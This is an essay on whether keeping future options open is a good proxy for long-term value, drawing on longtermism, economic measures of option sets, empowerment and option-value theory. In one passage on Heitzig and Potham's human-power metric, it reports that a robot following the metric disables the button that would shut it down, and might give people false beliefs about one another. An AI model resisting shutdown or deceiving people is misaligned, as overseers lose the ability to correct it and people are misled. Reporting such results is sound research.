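# Whether preserving future options is a sound proxy for good long-term outcomes

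## The claim to be judged and an example to test it on

Longtermism is the view that people today should take particular care that the far future goes well. Its defenders start from the size of that future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the expected number of future people, including any successors of comparable moral status, at a trillion trillion or more. They argue that with numbers this large, even a slight influence on the far future can outweigh the most good anyone could do in the present. But steering towards a good far future seems to require knowing what one is, and nobody knows that with much confidence. Common advice meant to avoid this problem is to keep as many good futures as possible within reach and let people who know more choose among them.

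An option here is a course or future that an agent could still bring about, and an agent's option set is all the options open to it at a given time. An outcome is a whole history of the world, including how each state came about. An end state is the condition in which the world finally settles, regardless of how it got there. Two countries that become republics, one by referendum and the other after a civil war, may reach the same end state but have very different outcomes.

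### The argument in three premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the advice an influential form in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom wrote that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, then "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly" has great option value, so we should preserve and ideally improve it. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Option value is the gain in expected value from being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of now. Bostrom concluded that we should prevent any existential catastrophe, since a future humanity that has great powers and tends to use them wisely is plausibly our best hope of a valuable future.

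What Bostrom wants to preserve is an ability. The popular advice speaks of preserving futures, and the two come to the same thing only if somebody with the ability will be there to pick among the futures. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, brings this out in a section titled *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. An asset normally has high option value when we are unsure whether we will need it and cannot get it back once it is gone. How much also depends on whether anyone will be able to choose later on better information. Adapted to the long-term future, the argument has three premises:

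1. Irreversibility: nobody will be able to reverse some of the choices we could make now.
2. Learning: later people will know more than we do, both about facts and about values.
3. Good use: later people will use that knowledge well.

Therefore, while we are unsure which future is best, we should avoid closing off good ones. The argument needs all three premises. If every choice were reversible, we could act on our best guess today and correct it if it proved wrong. If people in the future learned nothing new, their guess would be no better than ours, and if they learned more but ignored it, the learning would help nobody.

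Greaves and MacAskill describe what irreversibility requires. They treat each condition the world could be in at a given moment as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region that the path, once inside, will probably not leave for an extremely long time. If there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world has not yet entered either, then an act that changes the odds between them has effects that do not fade as the effects of most acts do. Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill also consider a world controlled by an artificial superintelligence, which could copy itself indefinitely and would not age.

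Entering a persistent state is one kind of lock-in, an event after which some feature of the world can change little or not at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, lists several candidates for this century, including a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources in space. The gravest lock-ins are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

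Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. The takeover is not strictly irreversible, but we have the same reasons to avoid it as we would if there were no chance of escape. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that a definition based on lost potential is equivalent if "potential" is properly understood. If so, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and so is the case for keeping an option open. A choice that our successors could reverse only with ruinous losses is nearly irreversible.

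The learning premise is easiest to believe about facts. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. By 2012, Greaves and MacAskill report, it had tracked over 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. Governments now know something important that no earlier generation could have found out. Learning about values is harder to show. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill points to the record of utopias since Plato's *Republic*, many of which now look dystopian, and expects our own designs to look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. The record shows that ideals change, but it shows improvement only if later judges are nearer the truth than earlier ones, and we can't settle that by observation as we can with asteroids.

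Arguments for preserving options often make it a condition that people will use those options well, without giving evidence that they will. Greaves and MacAskill argue that funding research into how to help the far future could be worth more than any direct attempt to help it, "provided that" later governments or philanthropists take due note of the results. They make a similar case for a sovereign wealth fund that saves until a good enough opportunity comes along, though they grant that each year carries some risk that a government will spend the money badly. Rozendal thinks the assumption of good use is the weakest part of the option-value argument, since survival doesn't guarantee wisdom or altruism.

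### Why moral uncertainty makes the advice attractive

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral view is right, and it can remain however many facts we know. Two people who agree on exactly what would happen if humanity died out painlessly next century may still disagree about how bad that would be. Greaves sets out some of the positions. Totalists measure a state of affairs by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so they naturally conclude that early extinction would be enormously bad. A "person-affecting" approach ties the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and its implications are less clear. People who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count extinction as bad, and some people think the harm humans do to other species would make early extinction good on balance.

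Nobody can draw up a plan for the best future that all these people would accept, but they seem able to agree, for now, on keeping options open. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open, and to travellers lost in the wilderness who climb to higher ground before deciding where to go. Education widens what the teenager can do, while the climb helps the travellers see where they can already go. The three-premise argument needs both, and advice that mentions only options leaves out the need to learn more about them.

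The popular version of the argument is that we have almost nothing to lose, and much to gain, by making sure our descendants get to decide. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses and rejects this version. The claim that we have almost nothing to lose certainly needs more support, because the advice is to preserve good futures, and the moral views it is meant to reconcile disagree about which futures are good. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness may regard a vast, populous future as a danger, while a totalist regards it as the main thing to be gained. Moral uncertainty gives people a reason to look for common ground, but preserving options may not provide it.

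### What would make options a sound proxy

A proxy is something easier to judge or pursue that stands in for what we care about. Longtermists need proxies because nobody can work out how each decision will affect the value of the next million years. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, reports Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that even mundane decisions, such as what to talk about over dinner, should promote "proxy goals which track far-future value". One candidate is the number and quality of the options we leave to later people, which would stand in for the expected value of the long-term future.

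For a proxy to be sound, more of it should generally mean more of the thing it stands for, across the acts people can actually choose between. This must remain true when people pursue the proxy directly, which is a harder test. Exam results, for example, may be a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers begin to teach for the exam. Results can then rise without pupils knowing more.

*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a worked case of this kind, about a neighbouring proxy. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", on which those pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Now suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk entirely, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity,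 and so make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Let the future without a world government be worth 1 if humanity survives, and let extinction be worth 0. Then:

- without the world government, expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
- with it, expected value is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Anyone who follows Maxipok must choose the world government and accept a loss of 0.04. Forethought splits such a result into an "existential impact", here a gain of 0.01 from the lower risk of catastrophe, and a "trajectory impact", here a loss of 0.05 from the worse future that follows survival. Tracking asteroids lowers the risk of extinction and changes little else, so the proxy and its target improve together. They can diverge when someone tries to lower the risk by any available means, because some of those means damage the future that they protect. The numbers are invented and are not evidence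 about actual world governments, but the example shows that a proxy can be good in most cases and still lead to the wrong choice in an important one. A policy of maximising options could fail in the same way.

### Two distinctions

Bostrom's phrase about preserving "and ideally improving" an ability joins two aims that can call for opposite policies. Preserving an option means stopping something from closing it, while adding one means making something newly possible, often by building new technology or institutions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an addition on the largest scale an "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Their example is the origin of life. They concede that one could call every missed eucatastrophe a catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition compares us with the best future we could have reached, but they find it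 more natural to think about events than about non-events.

The argument from irreversibility directly supports preserving options, because nobody can reopen an option that we close for good. It gives much weaker support to adding options, because we may still be able to create next decade what we don't create in this one. New options also carry risks. A cheap way of reaching other planets would let people settle them, but it would also let whoever got there first seize them.

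People also confuse valuing options as a means with valuing them for their own sake. In Bostrom's argument, options matter as a means, since we want to be able to steer because of where it will take us. Some descriptions of humanity's potential obscure this distinction. Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing *The Precipice* in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, reads Ord as defining our potential as the set of all possible futures that remain open to us. That set includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering. If extinction is bad because we lose the whole set, then it is bad partly because it prevents those horrors, which is an odd thing to believe. Maheshwari suggests either counting only good futures as part of our potential or saying that extinction is bad because we lose our positive potential. Either way, the value lies in the good futures rather than in openness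 itself.

There is a more serious case for valuing options apart from their results. Westeren, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, argues that the autonomy of future people is valuable, and that we can make sense of the kinds of options they will need for it even if we cannot predict what they will think a good life is. On this view, a person with only one path in life would lack something even if the path were excellent. But the view supports certain kinds of options for particular people, not as many futures as possible for humanity as a whole. Insofar as we value options for themselves, they are also part of the target rather than a proxy for it.

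### Two charters and a provisional rule

Imagine a world body with authority over space settlement. It can adopt charter A or charter B, each of which permanently fixes who may settle where and on what terms. Once settlers have left under either charter, nobody can call them back or redivide the territory. The body can also choose a provisional rule that allows no permanent claims and lapses unless the delegates renew it every ten years. Instead of renewing it, they can adopt one of the charters. The delegates disagree about which charter is better, partly because they don't know how distant settlements would develop and partly because they hold different moral views.

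The case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests delaying widespread settlement of space and large-scale extraction of its resources. The resources of the solar system alone could let one country or company turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. It is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set time, perhaps twenty years. Thomas Jefferson took a stricter view, telling James Madison that every law naturally expires after nineteen years.

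The closest precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began to negotiate definitive ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. So a provisional regime in space can work and can later be replaced by a lasting one. But this history cannot show whether the delay made the lasting agreement better.

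In the invented case, the option set today contains charter A, charter B and the provisional rule. If the delegates adopt A, they lose B for good. If they adopt the provisional rule, they preserve both charters as options, and if they spend the decade drafting a better charter C, they add one. A delegate who is certain that A is best and will stay best still has some reason to keep options open if they value openness for its own sake, but none if they value options only as a means. Adopting A now and adopting it after thirty years of debate may lead to the same end state, but the two histories are different outcomes.

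How the delegates should vote depends first on whether having more options makes good futures more likely. It may not if the people who inherit the options choose badly or if some of the options are dangerous. If the delegates made openness their goal, they would also need to know whether the ideal outcome is a settled space or a rule that they renew forever. They may also wonder whether they can leave the end state unspecified, as MacAskill does in proposing "viatopia", his name for a society that is well placed to end up close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet describe that future.

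## Choosing which options to count and how to measure them

The delegates voting on space settlement might say that the provisional rule keeps more options open than either charter. To check this, someone has to list the options and decide what "more" means. Economists have worked for decades on how to define "more", in order to compare how much freedom of choice people have. Their measures all start from a finished list, and drawing up that list involves four choices.

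### What goes on the list

Options belong to particular agents, so we have to decide whose options count. Adopting charter A means the delegates can no longer choose charter B, but it may let settlers choose their land and occupation, which the provisional rule forbids. Someone who counts only the delegates' options will therefore favour the provisional rule, but may favour A if they count only the settlers'. Anyone who counts both needs a way to add them up.

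The period over which options are measured matters too. In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe imagine that society can permanently save only one of two species. One is a rhinoceros, and the few other kinds of rhinoceros are all endangered. The other has many relatives, but only distant ones. Saving the second species preserves more variety now, while other kinds of rhino are still alive, but saving the rhino preserves more later, when it may be the only kind left. The choice depends partly on the discount rate, which is the rate at which we give less weight to benefits the later they come. A longtermist who hardly discounts later benefits will probably save the rhino.

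We must also decide how finely to divide the options. Charter A with a licence fee of 1 per cent and charter A with a fee of 2 per cent could be two options or one. Heitzig and Potham (2025) faced this problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they designed a measure of human power for AI systems to pursue. They considered treating every final state of the world as a separate goal, but decided against it partly because such a list works poorly when someone describes the world in more detail.

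Finally, an option may be possible even though nobody can take it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate, Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer but lives in a society that bars women from engineering. It is physically possible for her to be an engineer, but she cannot choose it. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, point out that people often choose only an action, while the outcome depends on what everyone does. A delegate can vote for charter B but cannot bring it about alone, so B is an option for the assembly but only a possibility for each delegate.

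### Counting

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave it a foundation by asking which rankings of option sets satisfy three axioms:

- Anonymity: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
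- Independence: if we add the same new option to two sets, or remove an option that both contain, their order stays the same.

They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by how many options they contain. By anonymity, {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both means {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, so adding c to both means {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} then ties with {c, d}, and similar steps show that any two sets of equal size tie. The other two axioms place every set above any smaller set inside it, so a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

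Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". To find which axiom leads to it, Foster weakened the others. If we require only that extra options never make a set worse, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If we also allow the ranking of two sets to change when an option they share is removed, we can count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Anonymity still limits us to this small family of rankings, so Foster regards it as the key axiom.

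The best-known objection to counting options is that near-duplicates add little. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, ask whether a few more blue trains would make transport in Atlanta more diverse. They also imagine a new left-wing party forming in each of two countries that have five parties. In one country, four of the five are right-wing with nearly identical platforms, so the new party gives voters something different. In the other, four are already left-wing, so the new party changes little. Counting treats the two countries alike, since both go from five parties to six.

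The objection also casts doubt on independence. Suppose one commuter can travel only by blue train and another only by car. Neither has a choice, so by anonymity they tie. Now give both of them a red train. Independence requires them to still tie, although one can now choose between a car and a train and the other only between two colours of train. The example uses only the half of the axiom about adding options, which Foster considers unambiguous. Anyone who accepts anonymity and thinks the colour of a train hardly matters must therefore reject even that half.

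Duplicates are a practical problem for anyone using options as a proxy, because an official told to maximise the number of options could succeed by drafting a hundred versions of charter A.

### Diversity

One fix is to count groups of similar options. Bossert and colleagues discuss a rule that sorts the options into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in a group resemble one another, and then counts the groups. The trains now form one group. But the rule does not account for degrees of similarity, and adding a compromise option may not raise the count. If charter y resembles both x and z, but x and z do not resemble each other, then {x, z} and {x, y, z} both form two groups.

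In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed using distances. Let d(x, y) be the dissimilarity of two options and v(S) the diversity of a set S. Then adding x to S increases diversity by x's distance from its nearest neighbour in S:

v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) = the smallest d(x, y) among all y in S.

Nehring and Puppe explain that the total can depend on the order in which we add the options. For example, three options might lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. If we start from 0 and add 1 and then 2, each step contributes 1, for a gain of 2. If we add 2 first, the steps contribute 2 and 1, for a gain of 3. The formula gives a single answer only if, among any three options, the two greatest distances are equal. Distances in an evolutionary tree meet this condition, but distances between political systems need not.

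Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from features instead. Each feature f has a weight λ(f), and

v(S) = the sum of λ(f) over every feature f that at least one member of S has.

A feature counts once, however many members share it. In an example using their animals and invented weights, the peculiarities of whales, rhinos and sharks weigh 2 each, while being a mammal and being a fish weigh 1 each. A whale and a shark together score 6, while a whale and a rhino score 5, since both are mammals. If we also count living on land, with a weight of 2, the whale and the rhino score 7 and overtake the other pair, so the ranking depends on our view of what matters about the animals. In *Preference diversity*, Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply the approach to groups of decision makers and offer several models that differ in which properties of a person's preferences add to diversity.

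Weights are hard to find, because any subset of the options might share a feature. Ten options allow 1,023 such subsets but at most 90 pairwise dissimilarities, so it is tempting to work with pairs. An example from Nehring and Puppe shows what we can lose by doing so. Suppose we describe future societies by four questions, such as whether they have a world government or settle space, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Compare these two sets:

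- 0000, 0011, 1010, 0110
- 0000, 0011, 1010, 1001

In both sets, any two societies differ on exactly two questions, so a measure based on pairwise distances gives both sets the same score. But the first set leaves all four questions open, while every society in the second set answers no to question two. A planner who checked only pairwise differences could lock in that answer without noticing.

On the measures so far, duplicates may add nothing, but they never do harm. They can do harm if people have time to look at only a few options, a case that Nehring and Puppe model as random sampling. Suppose a delegate picks a draft at random from a pile, puts it back, and picks again. If the pile holds one draft of charter A and one of charter B, the chance of seeing B is 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. If it holds nine drafts of A and one of B, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

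### The value of the best option

Neither the number of options nor their diversity depends on how good they are. The traditional measure in economics values a set only by how good its best member is, so if charter A is the best available, {A} is worth as much as {A, B, C}. This suits a delegate who is sure which charter is best and cares only about getting it, but not one who is unsure.

Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, allows for doubt by starting with a list of preferences that the chooser might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good on every preference in the list. Often the preferences disagree and the sets go unranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the ranking complete by giving each preference i a probability p(i) and a utility function u(i), and averaging:

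V(S) = Σ p(i) × (the highest u(i) of any option in S).

Suppose two moral views are equally likely. One values charter A at 10 and B at 2, and the other values A at 0 and B at 8. Then {A} and {B} are worth 5 each, and {A, B} is worth 9.

These methods show what counting assumes. If the list contains only one preference, Arrow's average is the value of the best option. Foster notes that the average can reduce to counting the options if the list contains every logically possible preference and all are equally likely. So counting suits someone who thinks a strong preference for blue trains is as likely as a preference for a car over any train, even though it looks neutral about values.

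### Empowerment and attainable goals

Some AI researchers measure options by how much an agent can influence the future. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced "empowerment", the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. If A is the action and S′ the later state, then

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)].

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s′|a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′. The sum is over all actions and states, and the maximum is over all ways of setting p(a). I(A; S′) is how much, in bits, someone would learn about the action from seeing only the later state. An agent with two buttons has 0 bits of empowerment if both light the same lamp, and 1 bit if they reliably light different lamps. If each button lights the wrong lamp a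 tenth of the time, the agent has about 0.53 bits.

Empowerment therefore ignores duplicate actions but still counts duplicate states. It also reflects lock-in, because it is zero in a state that an agent can never leave, where no action makes any difference, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper adds that maximising empowerment over a short period generally leads to different actions from maximising it over a long one. Heitzig and Potham note that empowerment is hard to compute, and that one substitute is the variance of the states an agent reaches by acting at random.

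Empowerment makes no reference to goals. A person who can produce a thousand patterns of static on a screen has nearly 10 bits of it. An alternative is to take n goals, ask how well the agent could do from its present state if it had each of them, and average the results:

average attainable value = (1/n) Σ V(g).

This is Arrow's formula with equally likely goals in place of preferences. Researchers have used related measures to discourage AI systems from closing off possibilities. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that such measures track what the machine can still achieve, when we should care about what people can achieve.

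### Measures of human power

The metric that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 is for an AI system, or "robot", that tries to increase people's power without guessing what anyone actually wants. For each goal g that a person might have, V(g) is the probability that the person would reach it. The estimate allows for mistakes, habits, social norms and ignorance of what others will do, so the metric counts options that people could really take. A person's power in bits is

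W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, usually with ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham raise each goal's probability to an exponent above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With an exponent of 2, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ (2 × 1) = 1 bit, while someone who can reach any of four goals, each with probability one half, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. A plain average of the probabilities over the same four goals would give both people the same score.

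Since people make mistakes, having more options can leave them with less power. Power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A person with six options would get the intended one 60 per cent of the time and have 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, those figures fall to 28 per cent and 0.65 bits.

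To combine W across people, let X = 2^W be each person's effective number of options. In its simplest form, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X across people low. Take two people with two sure options each, for a sum of ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the second person gains. Under this metric, gains to one other person therefore can't outweigh the loss of someone's last choice, though large enough gains to two others can.

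Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small simulated grid. A locked door that only the robot could open separated a simulated person from most of the grid, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, though nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The result shows that a robot can learn to help usefully from a measure of options. It provides little evidence about large societies, since the test had only one person, a handful of actions, and nothing dangerous behind the door.

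In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive much of the metric from axioms. Under the axiom they call neutrality, one person's power may depend only on how attainable the possible goals are, not on which goals they are. Making any goal more attainable must increase power, and adding an unreachable goal must not change it. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation gives the person more power. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, delaying every goal equally must not change how situations rank by power, and a person's powers in two unconnected situations must add up. They prove that these axioms determine the formula for W except for the unit and the exponent, which must exceed 1. V(g) becomes a discounted probability, so reaching a goal later counts for less.

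Further axioms govern the total for a population. The total must not depend on who holds which amount of power, and it must increase when anyone gains power or when a more powerful person passes some to a less powerful one. Adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW),

where the sum covers all people and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 then outweighs any gains to k others who start with 1 bit each, so long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 3, this protects a person's last choice against any gains to seven others. The paper extends the measure over time and across uncertain futures, but there the axioms allow a robot to seek inequality and risk as well as avoid them. Heitzig and Potham chose avoidance because they wanted a robot that behaves that way.

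The 2026 paper reports no experiments but proves several results about toy models. In one model, if a person gives the wrong order a tenth of the time, a robot following the metric asks for one confirmation before it acts. In most versions of another, the robot disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. The paper also suggests, without formal analysis, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. Measured power could therefore rise through deception, which few people would regard as an increase in their freedom.

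Neutrality also brings back the problem of duplicates. Suppose a person who can only accept charter A gains the power to set its licence fee at any of eight levels. If each level is a separate goal, the person's power rises from 0 to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list of goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. That would exclude many pointless distinctions, but only by relying on what people have tended to want so far. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals could go wrong.

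### Three sets of charters

Suppose the delegates must choose which of three sets of charters to leave to their successors. For simplicity, they agree on each charter's value on a scale from 0 to 10. They measure diversity by features, giving a weight of 5 to each distinct way of controlling land and 1 to the details of each charter.

| Option set | Number | Diversity | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
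| Set 1: four versions of charter A (private ownership), with different licence fees, worth 6 each | 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 |
| Set 2: charter B (common ownership), a science reserve and a land lottery, worth 5, 4 and 3 | 3 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 5 |
| Set 3: charter C (fixed-term leases) and a ban on settlement, worth 9 and 1 | 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different set first. A majority vote among them doesn't settle the ranking either, because two measures rank Set 1 above Set 2, two rank Set 2 above Set 3, and two rank Set 3 above Set 1.

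The diversity ranking depends on the weights. If the delegates swap them, giving 5 to details and 1 to the control of land, the scores become 21, 18 and 12, which is the same order as counting gives. They might well choose these weights if a high fee would shut poor countries out of space. Empowerment also depends on how the delegates describe the world. If each charter is certain to lead to a different state, the sets offer 2, 1.58 and 1 bits, again in the same order as counting. If the description leaves out licence fees, Set 1 falls to 0 bits and the order matches the original diversity ranking.

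One way to rank sets without weights is to say that a set offers at least as much as any set it contains. This method can't rank these three sets, because none of them contains another. Whether it can settle the delegates' original vote depends on what we count. If we count only eventual outcomes, the provisional rule ranks above charter A, since it leaves open everything that A would, and more. But if we count whole histories, ten years under the provisional rule exclude every history in which settlement begins now. Neither set then contains the other, so the delegates can say that the provisional rule keeps more open only if they judge that a ten-year delay matters less than the loss of B.

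Barberà and colleagues report a result, building on a theorem by the economist David Kreps, that also gives a general reason to doubt that any useful measure can avoid such judgements. Suppose that adding options never makes a set worse, and that an option which improves a set would also improve any smaller set within it. Then there is a list of preferences for which an addition is worthless exactly when, on every preference in the list, the set already contains something at least as good. Counting options, measuring diversity by features and taking the value of the best option all meet these conditions. Anyone who uses one of these measures therefore ranks sets as if from a list of preferences worth providing for, even if they never wrote one down. Heitzig and Potham's measures break the first condition, since adding options can reduce power, but they start from an explicit list of goals.

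A proposal on an online discussion forum runs into this difficulty. Its author suggested that utilitarians should maximise the number of choices open to humans and other beings, partly because happiness is so hard to define. The proposal counts only "meaningfully different" choices, to exclude trivial ones. Another contributor replied that we would need some notion of human preference to tell which choices are meaningful to humans. This seems right, and it removes much of the proposal's appeal, which was to avoid having to say what people value.

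Still, the judgement is less demanding than deciding which future is best. Delegates who disagree about private and common ownership can agree that the difference between the two matters more than a percentage point on a licence fee. But they may disagree about what else belongs on the list. A delegate who gives great weight to animal suffering will want it to include whether settlers may take livestock, and may regard two charters that both allow this as near-duplicates, however differently they divide the land.

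## Calculating when open options improve the future

The delegates can use a measure of options to estimate how much each vote would keep open, but not to determine whether keeping more open would make the future better. Economists took up that question in the 1960s by asking whether society should keep unprofitable parks.

### People who may never visit the park

In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, Weisbrod (1964) argued that closing a park can be inefficient even if its visitors value it at less than it costs to run. Suppose a private owner runs a park of giant sequoias and loses money despite charging each visitor the most that visitor would pay. People who might want to visit one day would also pay something to keep that possibility, but the owner has no way to charge them. If their payments would cover the shortfall, the public has reason to subsidise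 the park, even though some of these people will never come.

Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, conclude that "option demand" is significant when people are unsure whether they will want a good, nobody can store it, it has no close substitute, and restarting supply would be extremely expensive. Unclaimed territory in space seems to qualify, because it has no substitute and nobody could easily restore it once settlers had divided it.

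Weisbrod's critics doubted that he had found a separate value. One of them, Long, considered it an unrecognized form of consumer's surplus, the amount by which a good's worth to buyers exceeds its price. Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the payment to an insurance premium. As later economists defined it, this kind of option value depends on people's attitudes to risk, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reports general agreement that it can be positive or negative. For example, a fee for keeping the park open is due whether or not the payer ever visits. A cautious person may welcome the fee as insurance, or may dislike paying it without visiting in a year when money is short.

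Reiling and Anderson also ask whether we should credit a development project's output with option value if we credit the land it destroys. The delegates face the same question, because charter A would give settlers options they lack under the provisional rule. Weisbrod's argument therefore gives no general reason to favour the provisional rule.

### Learning before choosing

Ten years later, economists found an argument that holds even for people who are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices whose benefits will become clearer with time. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible choices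 too often, because they ignore the option of deciding later.

We can see the effect by assigning payoffs to the two charters. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the delegates don't know which. In state 1, private owners would run distant settlements well. In state 2, they would become tyrants whom nobody could remove. The delegates give state 1 a probability of 60 per cent and expect to find out which state holds before the provisional rule lapses.

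| Policy | State 1 (60%) | State 2 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt charter A now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adopt charter B now | 20 | 80 | 44 |
| Wait, learn the state, adopt the better charter | 100 | 80 | 92 |

If the delegates had to commit today, they should choose A, which is worth 60. Waiting is worth 92, so the option value is 92 − 60 = 32. This equals the chance that their best guess is wrong, 40 per cent, times the value they would lose by the mistake, 80. The two states could also be two moral views, provided that we can compare the stakes on a single scale.

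The gain does not depend on these particular numbers. Let A and B stand for the values of the two charters, which vary with the state, and let E mean the expected value. Then

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

The left side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because in every state the better of the two charters is worth at least as much as A, so its average value over all states is at least E[A]. That average is likewise at least E[B], so it is at least the larger of the two. The sides are equal only when one charter is at least as good as the other in every state that might occur, in which case nothing the delegates could learn would change their vote.

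Fisher stresses that the ability to postpone a choice and the information that arrives in the meantime have value only together. The charters show this clearly:

| | The delegates learn nothing | The delegates learn the state |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is available | 60 | 60 |
| A and B are both available | 60 | 92 |

Keeping B available adds nothing if the delegates will know no more in ten years than they do now, and research can help only if they have not already locked in A.

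Option value is worth having, but maximising it would be a mistake. Suppose someone drafts a compromise charter C, worth 70 in either state. The delegates could now get 70 by committing immediately. Waiting is still worth 92, since C is never the best charter once they know the state. The option value therefore falls from 32 to 22, although C has made nothing worse. Option value can also rise because people know less. Without C, if the two states were equally likely, option value would be 40, but waiting would be worth only 90. So a high option value may mean that today's choices are poor or that we understand them badly.

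*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) calculates an option value in money, using partly invented figures. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. It is perennial and resists several major corn viruses, so breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop. In the example, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The plant could still turn out to be worth more than the development, but planners can benefit from that discovery only if they have left the land undeveloped. Fisher and Hanemann put the option value at $0.328 billion, so planners should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

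There is little evidence from actual decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. They found that option value justified saving more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a much larger effect. The compensation people wanted for giving up a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvements. These results are a poor guide to the size of option value in decisions about the far future. But the Costa Rican result suggests that the delegates may gain more by studying how good each charter would be than by refining their estimate of option value.

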